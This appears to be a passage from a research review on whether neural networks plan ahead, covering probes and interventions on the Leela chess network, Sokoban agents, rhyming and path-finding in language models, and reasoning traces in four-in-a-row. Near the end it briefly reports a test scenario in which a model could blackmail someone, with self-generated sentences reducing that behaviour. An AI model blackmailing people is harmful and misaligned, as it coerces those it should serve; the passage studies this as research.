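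Probe accuracy at the seventh move was low, though still above that of a random network, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the network's limit. "Leela looks seven moves ahead" therefore describes the network's best case, on puzzles chosen for their long forced lines.

Probes could read information about the opponent's moves, but patching the squares where those moves landed had no clear effect when the player's moves landed on other squares. The network may not use this information, or it may use it in a form too spread out for patching to detect.

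Cruz also looked for more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so later moves in both lines affected the choice. Cruz could not determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces around two squares favors a certain move, without representing the second square as somewhere a piece will go later.

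### Solutions that Leela finds but does not play

Sandmann and colleagues examined what happens between look-ahead and the final move. They used the logit lens, which skips all layers after a given one and passes the activity at that point directly to the output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

In one puzzle, the network's preferred move changed with depth, from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice that forced checkmate became the preferred move only at the final output. Overall, playing strength increased with depth, from a rating of 351 with no layers to 2268 with all of them.

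In many other puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent after the earlier moves had been played, which ensured that it could play the rest of the solution.

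The three tests gave much the same results on the forgotten puzzles as on the solved ones, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that look-ahead had failed. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing the key entry in the layer-12 head had a larger effect than zeroing all the other entries together. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

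The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent of them the network played a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of the result was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. In 63.4 percent, the network still had the correct solution just before the last processing step.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured each layer's preferences using an old version of Stockfish's handwritten formulas for features such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers favored safer moves. They then adjusted the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions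 and lost 129. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

The adjustment probably does more than uncover finished answers, because it also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making a network more aggressive will help on puzzles full of sacrifices, whether or not the network had already computed the solution. A middle layer might also favor a sacrifice only because it is biased toward captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues have some evidence against this. They took forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they zeroed the one entry in the layer-12 head, the move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore decisive in a good share of cases, but in the rest the move stayed first without that connection.

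Sandmann and colleagues ran, on these positions, the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. Training would therefore have rewarded the correct moves if these positions had come up, so the objective did not cause the network's mistakes. A preference for safety presumably helps in most games, and the network carries it over to the rare positions where safety is the wrong choice. With enough external search, the full engine finds the winning moves.

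Lin and colleagues found a similar case in a newer Leela network. In the position with the queen and bishop, the network assigned a probability of 28.8 percent to the immediate checkmate and 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. Removing one of White's pawns, which had nothing to do with the mate, raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7 percent. Ablating a single feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. They traced the checkmate's low probability to the network giving too much weight to defense.

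A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still choose its move by a heuristic. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A network design called DRC learns to play it well through ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. It runs its three layers three times before each action and keeps its activity from one action to the next, so it can continue computation it began before an earlier action.

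In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would enter each square. Both kinds were far more accurate than probes trained on the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

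The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first but turned out to be blocked and was replaced by a longer one. To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way around, then altered the network's activity to mark the long one. The agent took the long way in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random alterations of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

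In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 percent of them 50 steps ahead. Changing the activity this probe uses redirected the box in 49 percent of cases. The probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but changing the activity it uses redirected the agent in only 7 percent of cases.

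That looks like information the network holds but hardly uses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) complicate this interpretation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected the network's 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square, and found that 59 held planned paths. For example, a high number in one channel means that a box on that square will move right. Changing these channels directly worked better than intervening through the probes. In the table, an intervention counts as successful if it could produce at least one of the alternative moves.

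| Predicted movement | Probe accuracy (F1, where 100 is perfect) | Success through the probe | Success through the channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 86.4 | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent | 72.3 | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so changing activity along the probes' directions was an imprecise way to change the plan. The agent channels also matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which lowers their score further. An intervention may therefore fail because the investigator changed the wrong thing, even if the network does use the information.

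Ablation supported the new labels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

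They could also read from the network's weights how it builds a plan:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels lengthen each piece, a little at a time. They favor continuing straight over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
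4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps only one was. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 grids solve a 40-by-40 level.

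### What extra thinking steps do

A thinking step shows the network the same board again without carrying out its action. Bush and colleagues found that over five of these steps, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the agent later did. During training, the network began to benefit from extra steps at about the time its plans could be decoded.

In 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, giving the network six thinking steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percent, but more than 16 led to a slight decline. The extra steps helped largely by preventing hasty, short-sighted pushes. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them, sometimes blocking the other boxes.

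The network also learned to take more time before acting. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, despite a 0.1-point penalty for every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these versions did so in place of many of the circling steps. Some circles may be accidents, but most seem to give the network time to compute. Russell and Wefald had asked when more thought is worth the time it takes, and here the network learned when to take that time without being programmed to.

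### One line, or several?

Look-ahead becomes search when a system generates several continuations and compares them. Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play and made no claim about search. Cruz went further, testing two lines and finding that later moves on each affected the choice between them.

Lin and colleagues add that Leela evaluates its leading moves largely in parallel. They listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the top two moves, and the lists overlapped by 7 percent on average. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2 percent. Some of this separation is built in, because Leela's output stage scores each move from the activity on its starting and landing squares. Separate features also don't necessarily represent separate sequences of future moves.

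This evidence supports at most the claim that Leela compares first moves, some of them with a continuation. A full game tree would also branch at the opponent's replies, and neither study of future moves found a clear separate effect of those replies.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network did not search over several plans, partly because they could find no stored value for each plan. The 2025 study showed two routes active at once and a mechanism that picks between them, which is closer to search. But the mechanism doesn't add up the reward from each route. The activity along a route does not weaken as the route gets longer, and the network usually picks the shorter route because it connects box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

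Both networks are therefore best described as doing something between heuristic choice and planning over a full tree of outcomes. The Sokoban network grows, prunes and selects pieces of routes, and Leela's choice of first move depends partly on what could follow it. Researchers have not observed either network doing backward induction.

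## Looking for plans inside language models

In chess and Sokoban, researchers knew where a plan might appear, because future moves correspond to squares on a board. Text has no such layout, so researchers look inside a language model for a representation of a word it has not written yet, and test whether that representation affects the words the model writes before it.

### What counts as a plan

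The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" contains a small planning problem. A model writes "an" before it writes "accountant", but "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next. "Bookkeeper" would need "a".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use such cases to define planning within a model's internal activity. In forward planning, some activity represents a later word or idea and causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same activity also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. On this definition, a model plans only if it does both. ("Backward" here means fitting earlier words to a later one. It is not backward induction, because the model need not compare the values of different outcomes.)

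Being able to predict a later word from a model's activity does not show that the model planned it. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far in advance, although the task requires no planning. Showing that the activity causes the later word is not enough either. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that activity might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" would not have affected the word in between.

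Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like the one about the accountant. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

To see why, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as words about accounting. They found these features with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce part of a model's computation using only a few active features at a time. Features for "accountant" were active before the model chose its article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in sentences where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models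 write "a" by default.

The planning features act mostly through other features, including ones that choose between "a" and "an". When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped, so there is little sign that an "accountant" feature favors "an" directly because the two words often occur together. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for their second task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model must write "is" before "1". Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

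This is planning by the definition above, but it reaches only one word ahead.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyme can test for planning further ahead, because the rhyming word comes at the end of the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

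Lindsey and colleagues found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had also contributed to the word "like" in the original line, through features that respond to comparisons.

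Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while adding one for "green" changed the ending when done at the newline but had no effect at other tokens. The researchers then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

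For the carrot poem, this evidence meets the whole definition, since the planned word was present early and affected both the ending and the words before it. How often the model plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model was not planning in the others or their tools missed the features. They describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The 70 percent figure comes from artificially added words, so it shows that activity at the newline can control the line, but not how often it does so without intervention.

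### The same test on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat this work on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters. Several groups have therefore tested models that anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then steered the model by adding 1.5 times the difference to its activity at a single token in a new poem. When they steered at the last word of the first line, every model shifted toward the new rhyme, in most cases about as often as it rhymed at all.

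To test whether a model had chosen the earlier words of a line to suit its rhyme, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. One line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had ended in "trick". If the model had planned the rhyme, the earlier words alone should make it more likely. In all 23 models, the filled-in word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme, the filled-in word matched the new rhyme at similar rates. Steering the answers to questions also changed the choice between "a" and "an" to suit the new noun. The researchers conclude that models with 1 billion or more parameters plan, though planning is weaker in small models.

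Hanna and Ameisen reached a less positive conclusion about couplets. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When they suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but the changed words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. With steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones.

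The features suggest how these models rhyme without much preparation. The models write most of the second line with little information about how it will end. Near the end, some features signal that the line is almost over, and attention retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also used features for a specific word such as "night" shortly before writing a phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen think these word-specific features may be the beginnings of longer planning.

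In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where models hold information about a coming rhyme as they write. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family, and the signal grew stronger with size. To test whether the models relied on this information, they used activation patching, copying activity from one first line into another that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear".

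Copying the activity at the newline produced the other line's rhyme in 67 percent of attempts with Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7 percent with any other model. Copying it at the last word worked in 42 to 90 percent of attempts in every model with at least 3 billion parameters. All the models except Gemma-3-27B therefore still take the rhyme from the word "fright", even when the newline also carries information about it. In Gemma-3-27B, that information moves from the word to the newline about halfway through the layers, and five attention heads do nearly all of the transfer. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the gap between 67 and 7 percent is too large for the small sample to explain.

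*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a similar negative result for one open model. When all the activity at the newline was replaced with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. That difference could easily be chance. The newline did contain information about the rhyme word, but the model did not detectably use it.

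### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where each group intervened and what it required as evidence.

| Study | Where it intervened | What had to change | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Newline | The last word and the words before it | Planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | Mostly the first line's last word | The rhyme, with earlier words that point to it | Planning in all 23 models |
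| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The rhyme, with earlier words that make it easier to reach | Forward but little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Newline and last word, separately | The rhyme only | Reliance on the newline in Gemma-3-27B alone |

Changing the activity at the word "fright" changes the model's record of the first line. A model that doesn't plan, and only looks back when it needs a rhyme, would also respond to this change. Successful steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence that the model has already chosen an ending. The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, and the two broadest studies agree on the results there. Maar and colleagues also steered at the newline and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test the Gemma 2 family.

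But a model could plan a rhyme without storing the plan at the newline. It could use the word "fright" while choosing each word of the second line, and so favor words that suit the rhyme. That would satisfy the definition used by Maar and colleagues, but Ma and Rui's patching test would miss it because they scored only the final rhyme. Their result is about where the information is located, so it doesn't contradict the claim that small models prepare for a rhyme.

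The difference between Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen is harder to explain, since both tested Qwen-3 models and examined the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the rest of the second line still gave clues to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while they compared the two sets of words. Strong steering may produce the rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a modest contribution from the words themselves. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search also missed a good share of the rhyme features. However, Maar and colleagues' test set a low bar, since it only required filling the gap better than chance. The most likely reading seems to be that these models prepare for rhymes slightly, which would make the two studies compatible.

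The tests also differ in whether a plan must be for one particular word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require a feature that points to a specific later word. Suppressing that feature must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. Given the carrot poem, Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model reached that word. A model that had chosen a rhyme sound but not a word would fail this test but pass the one Maar and colleagues used.

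The same small model, Gemma-2-2B, did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When it wrote the comma after the list's name, features for that later "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In other tasks, and even at neighboring tokens in the same program, the model did not plan ahead, so a yes-or-no answer about whether it plans would be misleading.

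### Does a model keep track of the branches it does not take?

A model can prepare for one ending without considering any other. Representing several possible continuations would be closer to what people mean by planning over a tree.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* tests this with the path-finding task mentioned earlier. The model reads a list of connections between numbered points and must write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each puzzle has two correct routes and one decoy, which shares no points with them. Routes contain four points in the short version and six in the long one, including the start and goal. The analysis uses only puzzles that the model solved, so in each one it wrote one correct route and left the other unused.

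The researchers compressed all of the model's activity on the puzzle, before it wrote anything, into one of a limited number of codes. They gave the unused correct route and the decoy codes as well. Then they measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if the codes are unrelated. If the result for the unused correct route divided by the result for the decoy is above 1, the model's activity carries more information about that route than about the decoy.

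| Training | Short: ratio | Short: puzzles solved | Long: ratio | Long: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several later tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models retain some information about correct routes they don't take. The advantage over the decoy is large on short puzzles and much smaller on long ones. On long puzzles, the model that solved more also had the higher ratio, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

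Mutual information alone does not show that a model is planning. A model's activity can be related to the unused route even if the model does not compare the two routes or use the unused one in its choice, just as two thermometers in the same city give similar readings though neither affects the other. The study did not alter the information about the unused route to see whether the model's answer changed.

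The size of the ratio is also hard to interpret. A ratio of 7.60 could mean 0.76 units of information against 0.1, or 0.0076 against 0.001. The absolute amounts depend on the number of codes allowed and on what the compression discards, so the researchers draw conclusions only from comparisons within the same setting. The ratio doesn't show that the model considers the other route 7.6 times as much as the decoy.

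*Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible sources for a signal like this. The model may have encoded the connections between points, which it needs for any route. It may have worked out where the alternatives lead. Or the probe used to read the model's activity may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself. More than one of these can be true. *Internal Planning in Language Models* doesn't train a probe to predict the routes, which makes the third source less likely, but its comparison cannot distinguish between the first two.

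Claude's poem is better evidence that an alternative can affect what a model writes, though it is only one example. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, and suppressing one led the model to write a line that suited the other. But Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model scored two complete lines and picked the better one, as search would require.

### How far ahead the signal reaches

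A rhyme is usually less than ten words away, but models that reason step by step write thousands of words before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that text and its conclusion they could predict in advance. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks.

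One task was to decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models counted the digits one by one in writing. In the smaller model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51 percent just before the last digit and 97 percent just after it. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 51 and 94 percent. In another task, deciding whether two points were connected, the probe could read the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop in writing.

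Deciding whether a count is odd or even is a severe test, because the last digit can always reverse the answer. If a model relies on its written count, its answer can't be detected until the end. The answer would be detectable earlier only if the model had already computed it internally, and these models apparently could not do that, since their answers were close to chance when they had to reply without reasoning. The result is good evidence against a hidden, finished solution on this kind of problem, but weaker evidence about problems where a partial calculation gives a useful hint.

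On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes did find a hint of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning, which Xu and colleagues call a "gist". On almost all tasks, the gist was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to skip the reasoning, so it looks more like a first impression than the result of a plan. It was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. Qwen3-32B could do so on 16 percent of the common-sense questions, where confidence in the gist was high, while average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

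The probes could also predict the next few tokens of the reasoning, but were less accurate for tokens further ahead. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. The probes could predict further ahead mainly in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as counting.

If a model outlines its full reasoning in advance, its internal state should also indicate roughly how long that reasoning will be. Xu and colleagues' probe predicted the length well in only two tasks. In both, longer questions lead to longer reasoning, so the probe could have relied on question length. It predicted poorly in the task about connected points, where that shortcut does not work.

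### Plans for whole paragraphs

Language models may carry topics forward more easily than exact words. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph from the activity of Llama 3.2 3B at the break before it. In one method, they inserted that activity into a second copy of the model, which had no other context, and let it write. In another, they trained a simple formula to turn the activity into a summary that a separate program could convert into text.

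The researchers scored the recovered paragraphs by how similar in meaning they were to the real one. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a model given nothing and 0.50 for one shown the first five tokens of the paragraph. A model that could read all the preceding text scored 0.82. The activity at the break therefore helped about as much as seeing the next five tokens. The recovered paragraphs were often about the right subject but seldom had the right details. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of the whole document from activity at its start, they got little beyond the general subject.

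This information seems to appear late. In Gemma-2-9B, text recovered just before a paragraph break had almost nothing to do with the next paragraph's topic (similarity 0.12). At the break itself, the similarity rose to 0.48.

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of readable information about later text, and they leave open whether the model uses it. Readable information alone does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard for planning. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The prompts described the document to be written, so the models' activity at a paragraph break could reflect the subject of the prompt without any decision about what comes next. The comparison with a model given nothing does not rule this out.

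### Plans that change along the way

A probe may fail to predict distant text because the model has no plan, or because it has one and later abandons it. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue for the second explanation. A person's prompt differs from text the model would write, so the model is uncertain how to continue and starts from a general habit. As the model's own text fills the context, its uncertainty shrinks and its plan settles.

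The researchers asked two models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion, to guess the heights of 60 random people one after another. As in the other studies, the models' activity predicted nearby guesses better than distant ones. But when the researchers kept the distance fixed at about three guesses ahead, the predictions became more accurate as the list grew. By the end, Llama's activity accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in the guesses about three ahead, and Qwen's accounted for almost all of it.

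This is consistent with their theory, but also with a more ordinary explanation. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repetition. If a list starts repeating a pattern, its later numbers become easy to predict, for the same reason as in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6.

In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around a certain average and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, the Llama model's first number averaged −1.9, which is the false first step the theory predicts, and its later numbers moved back toward 10. When it continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4. The Qwen model's first numbers, however, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of list at any of the seven averages tested. Both experiments used lists of numbers, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ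 for ordinary prose.

### Small models and the newest ones

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, every model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most have fewer than 35 billion. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model in 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and no published experiment described here has examined the internals of one. Most measures of planning rose with size in the models that researchers could test, so a negative result for a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

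Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, where they have to continue from their own mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and it still showed no sign of the answer until it had finished its written count. However, the model was small, and it was able to count in writing.

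## Checking whether written reasoning drives the choice

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. In a board game, the trace often reads like a search, with lines such as "if I play here, they block there". The models in the digit-counting task needed their written count to reach the answer, but a model may not use everything it writes. Researchers can test whether part of a trace affects the choice by deleting that part and having the model choose again.

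Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this with four-in-a-row, which van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. The game appears online less often than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorized good moves.

### From a trace to a tree

Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models, counting different effort settings of the same model separately. Every pair played four games. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return only a summary of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces.

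GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered playing, the second holds the opponent's replies that the model listed for each move, and so on. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, the two trees were identical 75 percent of the time, and when they differed, it was typically by a single move. GPT-5 found about as many deep moves as the person did, so the conversion did not make the traces look shallower than they were.

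The trees were shallow. The longest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), with averages for individual models from 1.00 to 3.48. This is less than the 4 to 6 moves estimated for people, but that estimate came from fitting a model to people's moves rather than from their written reasoning.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also won more at high effort than at medium effort, which is good evidence that the extra reasoning helped. A model's breadth, the number of first moves it considered, predicted its win rate, and adding depth did not improve the prediction. With only 14 models, and depth and breadth tending to rise together, this analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

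### Four rules for turning a tree into a move

Chen and colleagues then asked which rule best predicts a model's move from the tree it wrote. All the rules use the same kind of evaluation function, which counts features such as two or three pieces in a row and favors the center. Suppose a trace contains two moves, P and Q, and two replies to each.

| Move | Value right after the move | Values after the replies | Value if the opponent replies well |
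|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | −4 or 1 | −4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule uses only the value right after the move, so it picks P. The full-tree rule applies backward induction to the whole written tree and picks Q. The discount rule mixes the two values, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 on the deeper one:

P: (1 − γ) × 3 + γ × (−4) = 3 − 7γ

Q: (1 − γ) × 2 + γ × 1 = 2 − γ

Q is higher when γ is above 1/6. The no-tree rule ignores the trace and evaluates every legal move, so it would pick a move R that the trace never mentioned if R looked worth 4.

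People and models don't always take the option with the highest value, so each rule gives every move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value under that rule. The myopic rule gives P a probability of 73 percent, and the full-tree rule gives it 0.7 percent. If the model played P, that choice strongly favors the myopic rule over the full-tree rule.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the trace, so the list of candidate moves carries information about the choice. The list was most informative for models that considered only a few moves.

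Chen and colleagues tested whether the method could tell the rules apart by simulating players that followed each rule on the same trees. The fitting procedure identified the right rule both times for 12 of the 13 models.

The near-zero weights depend partly on the evaluation function. With a more general set of features, the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, and γ was zero for ten of them. But γ was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. All three weights are above 1/6, so a player with any of them would favor Q in the example. It therefore seems too strong to say that these models ignore deeper moves.

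Incomplete trees may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies to them, so more than three quarters of the candidates had no reply. The full-tree rule therefore often compares a position right after the player's own move with one where the opponent has also moved, and the second will usually look worse for the player. This penalizes the moves that a trace covers in most detail. If the model often plays those moves, the rule will fit its choices badly even when the model does use its look-ahead.

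A player that is myopic in this sense can still detect threats. If the opponent has three in a row with the fourth square open, the evaluation function lowers the value of the position without simulating the winning reply. The models whose fitted rule gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

### Deleting parts of the trace

The fitted rules show only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of every imagined move in it. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave each model its own shortened trace, and had it answer within 64 tokens, which left little room for new reasoning. As a control, they made the same edits to the largest branch the model had not chosen.

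| Edit to the trace | Move changed, chosen branch edited | Move changed, unchosen branch edited |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that imagine only the player's first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that imagine only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

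Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1 percent of moves. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed between a third and three fifths of them, so the written reasoning affects the choice. Restoring the paragraphs about the first move alone removed almost all of this effect, even though most of the written look-ahead was still missing.

The first-move paragraphs might include conclusions drawn from deeper look-ahead. For example, "So (2,4) is the strongest move" names only the candidate but could sum up an earlier analysis of replies. If the look-ahead led the model to write that conclusion, the model can still follow it after the look-ahead is deleted. The experiment shows that the models can do without the deeper paragraphs once the rest of the trace exists, but those paragraphs could still have influenced what the models wrote next.

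*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. The researchers cut a reasoning trace just before a given sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the outcomes with and without the idea in that sentence. Models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers resample until it no longer reappears.

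They also found that artificial edits can make reasoning look less influential than it is. In a test scenario where a model could blackmail someone, sentences written by hand to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Deleting paragraphs from a trace also leaves text that the model would not have written. A stronger test for four-in-a-row would restart each trace just before the look-ahead, then compare the moves the model makes when it writes the look-ahead with those it makes when it doesn't.

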